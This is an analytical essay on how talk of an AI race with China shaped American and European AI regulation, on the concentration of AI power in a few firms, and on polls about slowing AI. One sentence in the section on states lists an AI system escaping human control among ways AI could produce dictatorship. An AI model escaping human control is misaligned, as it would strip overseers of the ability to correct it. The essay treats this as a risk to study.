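Obernolte and Trahan's next version, the FRONTIER Act of July, would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. It would stop states from imposing new duties on them in only three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws would survive. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November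 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In eighteen months the leading proposal had moved from barring nearly all state AI rules to overriding only those weaker than the federal rules.

At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia opposed even the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He used AI's speed as a reason to let states keep legislating, whereas people who want fewer rules often argue that AI moves too fast for legislators.

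### A promise instead of a law

In September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies said they favoured a slower pace. Trump responded that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

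That day he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps*, 2026).

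The main alternative to the accord was the binding law that Dario Amodei had asked for. Two weeks earlier, Trump had explained his refusal of a slowdown by saying that whoever wins AI wins. But someone who fully accepted the Regulation Sacrifice would not have asked for auditors either. The accord fits a milder belief, that companies should take precautions but the government shouldn't force them to. Its weakness is that a company under pressure from a rival can quietly take fewer precautions, and the government can't penalize it.

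### Rules that passed all the same

Several states passed AI laws while the federal government argued. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, less than three months after the Senate removed the ban. The law requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027. California passed another measure, SB 813, in 2026, and Illinois passed SB 315.

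Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

These laws are strong evidence against the idea that talk of a race stops governments from making rules. But they may also show which rules can become law. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. SB 53 instead requires openness and lets developers release models without a permit. By the earlier calculation, it puts them at almost no disadvantage in a race. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, however, was that it picked out models by their size rather than by how dangerous their uses were.

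### Europe's postponement

The European Union also relaxed its rules, but with much less talk of beating rivals. Its AI Act requires companies whose systems do high-risk work, such as screening job applicants, to assess the dangers and keep records. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

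The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 mainly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and many countries had not yet appointed supervisory authorities. It also wanted to cut costs for business. Abiri notes that earlier that year the Commission had declared its ambition to become a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness, so worry about falling behind may have played some part. But even without competition from China and the United States, legislators could have had good reason to postpone duties that companies didn't know how to meet.

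### Why officials decided as they did

The table sets the American decisions beside the European one.

| Decision | Main arguments for fewer or later rules | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on state laws, 2025 | Race with China, differing state rules | Ten years, five years with exemptions, none | No ban |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Race, bureaucracy | Put pressure on strict states or leave them alone | Agencies to consider states' rules when awarding money |
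| Executive order, December 2025 | Race, differing state rules, bias | Sue and withhold money, or wait for Congress | Lawsuits, but no federal law |
| House bills, 2026 | One national rulebook | Three-year freeze, bar in three areas, federal floor | No law by 1 December |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Race, fear of stifling AI | Binding law or voluntary promises | Voluntary promises |
| EU delay, July 2026 | Missing standards, cost to business | Keep the dates or postpone | Postponed by 12 to 16 months |

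Lobbying explains some of this. The Action Plan and the order gave OpenAI and Google much of what they had requested in March 2025. In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that investors and executives, including Marc Andreessen's firm, were putting more than $100 million into political groups that opposed strict AI rules. The race argument was also useful to technology companies before the AI boom. Abiri describes notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a 2018 Senate hearing, which warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Because the same argument has been used against competition law and later against AI safety rules, it seems to be more a way to avoid regulation than the real reason for opposing it. But the order of events doesn't prove that companies changed anyone's mind, since the administration may have agreed with them already. Lobbying also failed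 to save the ban in the Senate or to stop Connecticut. The companies don't all agree either, and Anthropic's chief executive wants a binding law.

Party only partly explains these decisions. Democrats run California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut, and a Republican administration wrote the order. But Republicans helped defeat the ban, a Republican wrote Utah's bill, and a Democratic governor signed Colorado's weaker act. Republicans were divided partly by an older disagreement about whether the federal government should overrule the states.

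Some people want the same rules in every state. Matt Schruers, who runs CCIA, told the December audience that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for a consistent national standard. He cited states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. This is a real problem, and it has nothing to do with China. CCIA's figures are less persuasive. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. It also estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects if firms adopt AI faster.

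A strict national law would make the rules as uniform as a lenient one would. Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" standard, so he wanted light rules as well as uniform ones. The companies' response to Trahan's floor would show whether they also want light rules, because a floor strong enough to satisfy California would give them nearly uniform but stricter rules.

Sincere concern about China is harder to assess. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China came in the same month as Trump's order. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Someone who thinks a month's lead is worth more than any safety rule should be very reluctant to sell a rival the chips it needs to catch up, though David Sacks can reply that selling chips is how America wins. A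 sincere fear of China is compatible with either view of regulation, since members of both parties in Congress have been pushing for tighter controls on chip sales, and many of them oppose freezing state laws.

### What the race story itself changed

The decisions show that the race argument was not enough to produce deregulation, since the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1, and that it wasn't always necessary, since Europe postponed its rules mainly for other reasons. It could still have made the difference in a close decision. Trump might not have issued an order after the Senate vote if he could not have said the country was in a race, though this can't be tested.

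The race argument's effect on how people argue is easier to see. Cantwell promised that rules would speed up American leadership, and the members of a new AI safety caucus in the House say they want to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing that leadership. Sam Altman told senators in May 2025 that he wanted sensible regulation that "does not slow us down". Supporters of a rule now have to show that it won't make America lose its lead, while opponents seldom have to show that it would. That favours disclosure rules, which take little time to follow, over rules that could hold back a model's release.

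People openly argued about almost every option in the table, and the side that talked most about the race lost some of the arguments, so this is not foreclosure in the strict sense. Options that hardly came up are a better place to look for it. The federal proposals described here deal with audits, reports and who may write the rules, and none would clearly let the government stop a dangerous model. Officials may have weighed such a power and rejected it, or they may never have considered it. Abiri reports that American officials reject a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it, an argument that others can answer. In November 2026 Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked Congress to give the government authority to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk. If a committee takes up the request, its hearings would show whether members reject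 the power for reasons they can defend or drop it without argument when someone mentions China.

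## Concentration of power in a few firms and states

The company that builds an AI model usually decides whether to release it, unless Congress gives the government power to halt dangerous models. Critics think that describing AI as inevitable helps keep such decisions in a few hands. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, a 2025 essay for the magazine Noema, James O'Sullivan argues that the executives who warn about superintelligence while building it have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". In return, he says, they get huge investment, light regulation and the authority to decide for everyone else.

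A few organisations can hold power over AI in three ways. They can control the chips, data centres, money and skilled people that AI needs. They can decide what developers build and who may use it. They can also be the source that others trust on what AI is and where it is going. An organisation can have one kind of power without the others. The Taiwanese company TSMC, for example, makes nearly all the leading AI chips but does not choose which models its customers train.

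### Who decides, who owns and who is believed

Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI). Universities alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11, together about 44 per cent of the total. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for their performance, historical importance or number of citations, so a small model that a hospital built for its own use would probably not be counted.

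The developers also control access. Customers could use 45 of the 95 models only by connecting to the developer's computers, so the developer can change the price or the rules, or withdraw the model.

Even inside a company, it may be unclear who decides. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned within days and most of the board left. O'Sullivan concludes that the affair "was never about saving humanity" but about profit. The affair shows that a funder and the staff could overrule the board, but not why they did. Employees may have trusted Altman, feared for their jobs, or both.

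Control of the computing resources used for AI is very uneven. Stanford HAI estimates, mostly from companies' financial reports, that chips designed by Nvidia provided over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The United States had 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, though this count ignores their size. According to Neff's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* (2025), two American companies controlled 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, which customers rent over the internet. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026).

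Talent is more spread out. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, but the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Switzerland and Singapore have the most per head.

When outsiders cannot examine an AI system, journalists and legislators have to rely more on its developer's account, though nobody has a good measure of who is believed about AI. Developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai.

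*Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), a report from the AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, argues that the idea of AGI makes this dependence worse. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has dismissed the climate costs of data centres, arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change and AI may do it for them. Anyone who accepts this will listen to AI developers about the climate and may pay less attention to people who know about flooded homes or international treaties. Nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI face a similar problem.

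Brennan and colleagues contrast the executives' confidence with a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 per cent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Models have improved a lot since then, so researchers might answer differently now. The survey also doesn't show whom the public believed.

O'Sullivan adds that warnings about extinction distract from harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their every movement. He points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its strictest duties on developers of the largest future models, but concedes that the European Union's AI Act also covers present harms. Brennan and colleagues go further, saying that such warnings help companies by making their products look powerful. Their own account of California's SB 1047 counts against this, because the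 bill was a response to those warnings and large parts of the industry fought it.

Groups outside companies also influence how people understand AI. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power developers use, even when they won't disclose it. O'Sullivan credits much of the spread of the idea of superintelligence to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. Its supporters paid for research and took jobs in government.

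### Better us than them

Developers who warn of AI's dangers but build it anyway often reason that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful developers to build it than reckless ones. To stay ahead, they argue, careful developers need money, chips and freedom from rules that would slow them down.

Anthropic makes part of this argument in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. Anthropic admits that its position is peculiar, since it is building a technology that it thinks may be among the most dangerous in history. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company believes that powerful AI is coming whether or not any one company builds it, and that developers who care about safety should therefore be at the frontier.

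Anthropic has a serious defence for building leading AI models. If it closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on building them. A company with a leading model can study its dangers directly, and other companies may listen to it. Other laboratories would hardly have endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace so quickly if he had been a critic with no model of his own.

The argument that "we would be more careful than the others" depends on the claim that AI is coming anyway. Without that claim, people could still ask whether anyone should build the system, and a promise to be more careful would not settle that question. The claim can mean different things, and each meaning supports a different conclusion.

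| What "AI is coming" means | Is a careful developer at the frontier useful? | Should rules leave that developer alone? |
|---|---|---|
| It will come whatever anyone does | Yes, if it really is more careful | Only if the rules would not reach its rivals |
| It will come unless many act together | Yes, until they do | No, if the rules cover everyone |
| It is very likely under present incentives | Perhaps, but changing the incentives may help more | No, because rules can change incentives |
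| It is too far along to reverse | Yes, for systems like those that exist | No, because people can still decide about the next ones |

Anthropic's claim, as Business Today reports it, concerns what happens if any one company stops, and leaves open what would happen if they all did. It can therefore justify staying at the frontier for now, but not freedom from rules, because a law binding every developer would remove much of the reason to hurry. Amodei accepts this when he asks for such a law. Developers have not always supported regulation so consistently. Brennan and colleagues note that Altman told Congress regulation was "essential" and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Anthropic at first opposed SB 1047 and later said only that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

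A developer can't justify freedom from rules without also claiming that the rules would bind it and not its rivals. An American law can't directly bind a laboratory in China, so this part of the argument depends on the race narrative as well.

The "us" in the race narrative is also a problem, because every developer can use it. O'Sullivan describes companies that justify their speed by pointing to the Chinese, to Meta's open releases or to some unknown competitor. These companies can't all be the most careful, and outsiders have little means of checking which one is.

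A careful company can increase the danger by joining an AI race. Suppose a reckless company working alone would build a powerful system with a 20 per cent chance of disaster. A careful company, whose own system would carry a 10 per cent risk, then enters the race, and each is equally likely to finish first. If neither hurries, the overall risk falls to 15 per cent. But if competition makes both hurry, and their risks rise to 28 and 16 per cent, the overall risk becomes 22 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

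Worry about AI has led people to start new AI developers. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to ensure that AI benefits humanity, and some of its executives later left to found Anthropic as a safer alternative. New developers make the industry slightly less concentrated, but power stays with the few people who can raise billions of dollars.

O'Sullivan says the reasoning "forecloses any possibility of genuine pause". Anthropic's delay in training its next model, announced within a year of his essay, suggests that his claim was too strong, although the company itself chose the delay and its length.

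Altman (2026) offers a different defence in *Our principles*, presenting a choice between a future in which a small group holds power and one in which power is spread widely. OpenAI (2026) promised in its policy agenda to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman offers people access to AI, not a choice among many competing providers, so OpenAI could stay at the centre. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that Altman also admits his company is a much greater force than it was a few years ago, and defends its expansion. Access is valuable, since a chatbot can help someone without a lawyer to understand a contract, but it gives that person no say over what OpenAI builds next.

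### Would a few firms dominate anyway?

The narratives may have little to do with the concentration of power in a few firms. Some industries end up with few firms because large producers have lower costs per unit, which economists call economies of scale. Suppose that a model costs $1 billion to develop and $5 a year to run for each user. In the first year, a company with 500 million users spends $7 on each, while a newcomer with 10 million spends $105. The newcomer can't match the larger company's prices.

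Good evidence supports this explanation. Stanford HAI finds high barriers at every layer of the hardware supply chain, because newcomers need decades of experience, special equipment and a great deal of money. Some of today's leaders were also powerful before the AI boom. Neff traces Amazon's position to the 1990s, when it took heavy losses to grow. It then began providing computing services to other companies. Brennan and colleagues argue that Amazon, Microsoft and Google gain whether AI becomes more or less expensive to run, because customers need their data centres either way.

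Brennan and colleagues reply that building ever larger models was itself a choice, one that suited companies with the most data and computers. The choice also had a technical reason. By their own account, it became clear around 2012 that existing methods improved substantially with more data and computing power.

Smaller models are a viable but limited alternative to the largest ones. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) than Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI calls their results comparable on several tests. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, though, the Olmo 3 model scored about 78 per cent and Grok 4 about 93. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading American model at a much lower reported cost, but Brennan and colleagues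 concede that improving on the most advanced models still takes enormous computing power.

The narratives probably matter more for attracting money and public favours. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, although it had lost $5 billion. By September 2026 it was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters's *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Investors can infer from economies of scale that a few firms will win, but not how much there is to win, so they have to believe somebody's account of the future. Amazon's early investors also had to believe such an account, though it didn't include the claim that AI was inevitable.

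Public favours to data centres also have more than one cause. The US Department of Energy identified sixteen federal sites for data centres, and the Trump administration has defended building on federal land as a way to keep America's "global AI dominance". But in 2019, before the boom in chatbots, Indiana exempted data centres from sales tax for up to fifty years. Brennan and colleagues calculate that one very large data centre would pay $492.6 million a year for electricity, on which a 7 per cent sales tax over fifty years would come to more than $1.7 billion. States offer such exemptions to compete for investment, and will do so with or without a race against China.

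Economies of scale explain much of who owns AI resources, but they do not justify letting the owners make the decisions. Electricity networks also have large economies of scale, and governments usually respond by regulating their prices or owning them. Anyone arguing that AI companies should be treated differently needs another reason, such as the claim that AI is unstoppable or that rules would mean losing the race.

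### Rules, open models and states

Regulation can make concentration worse. If every AI developer had to pay $2 million a year for audits, the cost would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20 per cent for a start-up earning $10 million. Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as the FRONTIER Act would. Licensing also favours established companies, which can keep selling their products while newcomers wait for permission.

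The effect of a slowdown on concentration depends on whom it stops. If all developers halt for a year, a company that was six months ahead keeps its lead and gains another year to win customers. If the law stops only models above a certain size, smaller rivals can catch up to that size.

Brennan and colleagues argue that well-made regulation helps newcomers by creating stable conditions and fair competition, but they offer reasoning rather than cases. The industry's behaviour gives their claim some indirect support. SB 1047 applied only to the largest models, and if their developers had expected it to protect them from competition, more of them would have welcomed it. The suspicion that large companies want regulation for this protection is more plausible now that some of them are asking for national rules. OpenAI did so in September 2026, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory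 national AI safety rules* (2026). Legislators could test a proposal by asking whether a company with fifty employees could comply with it.

Competition law works more directly against concentration. In 2024 an American court found that Google held an illegal monopoly in internet search. While the court was considering remedies, OpenAI expressed interest in buying Google's browser, Chrome. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even a famous AI company depends on the large firms to reach customers.

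Releasing open-weight models spreads power in another way. Users can keep running such a model if the developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. Criminals can also keep running it, and they can remove its safeguards. Much of the power stays concentrated, however, because the developer still decides whether to release the next model, and many users will rent computers from Amazon or Microsoft to run the current one. To learn how a model was made, outsiders also need its training code, which developers made fully open for only four of the 95 notable models of 2025.

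Government control of AI may only shift power from companies to the state. *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes three ways AI could produce a dictatorship: the head of a company could use it to seize power, a government could use it to make opposition impossible, or an AI system could escape human control. Taking AI away from companies addresses only the first danger and could make the second more likely. Governments already use AI to watch people. Neff notes that British police have scanned faces on London's streets and at a Beyoncé concert.

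A government with independent courts and real elections is easier to hold to account than a company that answers mainly to its investors. That advantage disappears where one party controls the courts and the press. Companies and governments also often work together. The sociologist Burrows (2026) describes AI infrastructure as aligned with both concentrated private ownership and government purchasing. Google, for example, dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

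Some measures give people more say without changing who owns the data centres. In *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, Daly (2026) proposes that before a school board or public agency signs an AI contract, it should publish in plain language what data the system needs, who may use it and who can suspend the system. The people affected would then have time to object, and the agency would have to explain which objections changed the contract. Daly runs a project that develops decentralised digital infrastructure, so she has an interest in spreading control. Her proposal would work equally well with a system from OpenAI, a small company or the state, if the agency is willing to refuse the contract.

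## What the public expects and what it wants

A nurse may expect her hospital to buy an AI system, believe a new law could still prevent it, feel that nobody in charge would listen to her, and want the purchase delayed. She could hold any one of these attitudes without the others. News reports often confuse them, treating a poll in which most people expect powerful AI as evidence that people have given up.

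Claims that AI is inevitable may deprive people of a choice if they want slower AI but keep quiet because they think nobody can stop it. People whose only reason for expecting AI to spread is that companies are investing so much in it are making a forecast, and they may still vote to change the outcome.

### Expecting AI and believing that nobody can stop it

Pollsters often ask about expectations. In a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist at the end of May, 19 per cent of Americans expected AI to affect their lives a great deal, 33 per cent expected some effect, 26 per cent a little and 12 per cent none. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

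Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) came closest to asking about inevitability. It reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and commissioned by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter demanding a pause. Respondents read a description of "expert-level" AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks; 75 per cent thought companies would develop it and 15 per cent thought something would prevent it. For "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best human performance, the figures were 67 and 23 per cent.

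Bryson Gillette calls this "perceived inevitability", but the question does not support that phrase because respondents said what they thought would happen, not what governments could achieve if they tried. Those who expected prevention could also have been thinking of technical obstacles.

Another poll is easy to misread in the same way. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025) reports that 63 per cent of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled for Yahoo in October 2025 thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Someone who fears this may still think people can prevent it. In the same poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 per cent must have called both outcomes likely. The two outcomes are hard to reconcile, which suggests that some respondents agree with most of what a pollster puts to them.

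The plainest statements that it is too late to stop AI come from readers' comments on a Live Science poll. In September 2025 the magazine asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 who answered, 46 per cent wanted to stop AI development now and 30 per cent wanted to delay it until there were proper safeguards. But most of those who also left comments thought things had already gone too far for either, according to Live Science's *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle*. Readers who volunteer their opinions don't represent the public, and nobody counted how many of the commenters had also voted to stop.

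No national poll seems to have asked whether governments could stop AI if they chose to. Academic surveys have asked related questions. For example, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in several countries how predictable AI's consequences were, but someone could find the consequences unpredictable and still think AI would be easy to stop.

Claims about a gap between what people expect and what they want therefore rest mostly on combining answers to separate questions. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 57 per cent thought that companies should never develop expert-level AI or should do so only once it was proven safe and controllable, and about half expected companies to develop it quickly with minimal safeguards. The share who held both views could be anywhere from about 7 per cent to about 50 per cent, so these totals don't establish that half the country expects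 something it opposes. Finding the actual share would require a table showing how people who gave each answer to one question answered the other.

Interviews can show how the attitudes combine in one person, though not how common each combination is. The Associated Press (AP) interviewed several people who had answered its September 2026 poll, in a story the Los Angeles Times published as *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", he said. "It's going to evolve." Kelly Opp, a Republican in New Mexico, also thinks that AI "progresses fast on its own" now that it has started. She said the speed doesn't bother her, but she worries that people will overuse AI and grow lazy.

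### How many want it slower

The AP and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent said AI is developing too fast, 8 per cent said too slowly and about a quarter said the pace is right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six per cent of Democrats said "too fast", compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. A CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,051 adults a week earlier found that people wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it, partly because of competition with China (CBS News, 2026, *Will AI harm humans?*).

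Both polls followed Dario Amodei's 12 September call for a slower pace, but the preference is older. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that campaigns for caution, had YouGov ask 1,001 voters whether they wanted to slow AI down or speed it up. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 per cent chose to slow it down and 8 per cent to speed it up.

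Several pollsters have asked people to weigh the speed of AI development against other priorities. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Benedict Vigers and Justin Lall of Gallup, reports a 2025 survey done with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group concerned with technological competition. Other polls appear in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), on an Axios and Harris poll, and Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). HarrisX's *Our Partnerships* (2026) page also lists a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll.

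| Reported by | Date and sample | What people chose between or rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Beast | May 2025, the public | Companies get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast despite errors | 77% to 23% |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025, adults | Keep rules for safety and data security even if development slows, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
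| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025, 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
| Fox News | December 2025, 1,001 voters | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| HarrisX | September 2026, voters | Safe use of AI, or competition with China | About two-thirds for safe use |

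Caution was the more popular choice every time, across different pollsters and over more than a year, but the options were not evenly balanced. Few people will say that companies should rush and make mistakes. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, which suggests that rules already exist, and did not ask which rules people had in mind. None of the questions specified how long a delay would last or what people would lose by it.

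Legislators also cannot work out what to do from the answer "too fast". The Sentience Institute, an American research group that studies how people regard AI and other possible minds, asks more specific questions. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI by averaging responses to three statements, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements express support for public campaigns to slow AI, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation. The last rating is reversed before averaging, so a person who agrees with everything gets no more than a moderately high score. A separate measure covers bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient machines. A respondent can therefore be strongly for slowing AI and against banning any of it, which seems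 to be roughly where the CBS poll found the public.

Some polls find a more favourable mood. HarrisX interviewed 2,011 registered voters in July 2026 and found that 56 per cent had a favourable view of AI and 36 per cent an unfavourable one (Barrab, 2026, *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*). In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society and 42 per cent thought it good, though half said it was good for them personally (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The two polls asked different questions, and people can like a tool that helps them at work but dislike what it does to everyone else.

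The HarrisX poll also bears on the progress narrative, since 71 per cent of voters agreed that AI was the start of a new industrial revolution. *An AI hate wave is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that graduating students in Florida booed Gloria Caulfield, a property executive, when she told them much the same thing in the spring of 2026. People may accept the comparison without welcoming it, because they learned at school that the industrial revolution involved child labour.

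### Has talk of inevitability changed anyone's mind?

To find out whether calling AI inevitable changes what people want, researchers could tell some randomly chosen people that AI is certain to come, tell others that it depends on what governments decide, and compare the two groups' answers. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* instead tests how people choose between designs for regulation. There also seems to be no randomised comparison of race and safety messages that reports how far each moved opinion on slowing AI. The Sentience Institute's researchers asked some questions in opposite forms, but they report in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) that the survey was too long to vary the wording systematically.

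Such an experiment would not be new in kind or very expensive. GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, from an earlier survey of Americans, randomly assigned people to different versions of its questions. Suppose 64 per cent of a comparison group say that AI is developing too fast, and a message about inevitability lowers this to 59 per cent. An experimenter would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Ordinary national polls sometimes have that many. A third group, told only that AI is very likely, would show whether certainty matters as much as it did in the psychologists' experiments on speed limits and phone bans, where people became more favourable to a restriction that seemed certain and resisted one that did not.

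Without an experiment, the polls offer only weaker evidence, and most of it suggests that people who expect AI aren't resigned to it. Bryson Gillette scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 86 per cent expected companies to develop expert-level AI, and 71 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions. Among low scorers, the figures were 59 and 45 per cent. If expecting AI made people accept it, one would expect the high scorers to be less opposed. But knowledge may produce both views, so this comparison can't show the effect of the expectation alone.

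Polls repeated over time show a similar pattern. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reported that the share of Americans who agreed that AI needs careful management rose from 83 per cent in 2018 to 91 per cent in 2023. The statement is mild, so agreeing with it commits people to little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a more pointed question twice in 2026. Between February and March, 65 per cent of 1,330 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and between June and July 68 per cent of 1,320 said so, a rise small enough to be chance. People heard a great deal in those months about how fast AI was advancing, and their support for regulation did not fall. They also heard about its dangers, which may have offset any effect of hearing about its progress.

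### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American, although China plays a large part in the debate. An Ipsos survey in 2024 found that 83 per cent of respondents in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent in the United States. The Chinese respondents answered online and were more urban and better educated than the general population. People in China may also be reluctant to criticise something their government promotes. A person who sees many benefits in AI may still want it to arrive more slowly, which the question did not cover.

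*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) describes a newer survey, which Ipsos ran in January 2026 with 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers views on digital technology and AI in various areas of life. The researchers added questions about military AI, including opposition to weapons that kill without human control, and about general attitudes to AI and trust in the major powers. They warn that nine countries do not represent world opinion, but the survey did ask people on both sides of the supposed race the same questions, which few polls do.

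Nobody can say with confidence whether the Chinese public wants AI to develop more slowly. There is little evidence for an American politician's claim that Chinese people are eager to win, or for a critic's claim that ordinary people everywhere want to slow down.

### What happens when China comes into the question

Most Americans believe there is a race. In the Gallup survey, 85 per cent agreed that countries were already competing for the most advanced AI, and 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than others. Yet 80 per cent wanted to keep safety rules even if that meant slower development. At least 59 per cent must therefore have thought a US lead was important and also wanted to keep the rules, so people can accept the race narrative's first premise without accepting its conclusion.

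Polls with very different headline figures may describe the same public view of winning the AI race. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026, 43 per cent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important and another 34 per cent considered it somewhat important. The total of 77 per cent is close to Gallup's 79, but a campaigner for speed can quote 79 per cent and a campaigner for caution can quote 43. Pew also found that 36 per cent thought China was ahead in developing AI, 12 per cent thought the United States was, and a third were unsure. Adults aged 65 and over were more than twice as likely as those under 30 to consider American leadership extremely or very important, by 56 to 26 per cent.

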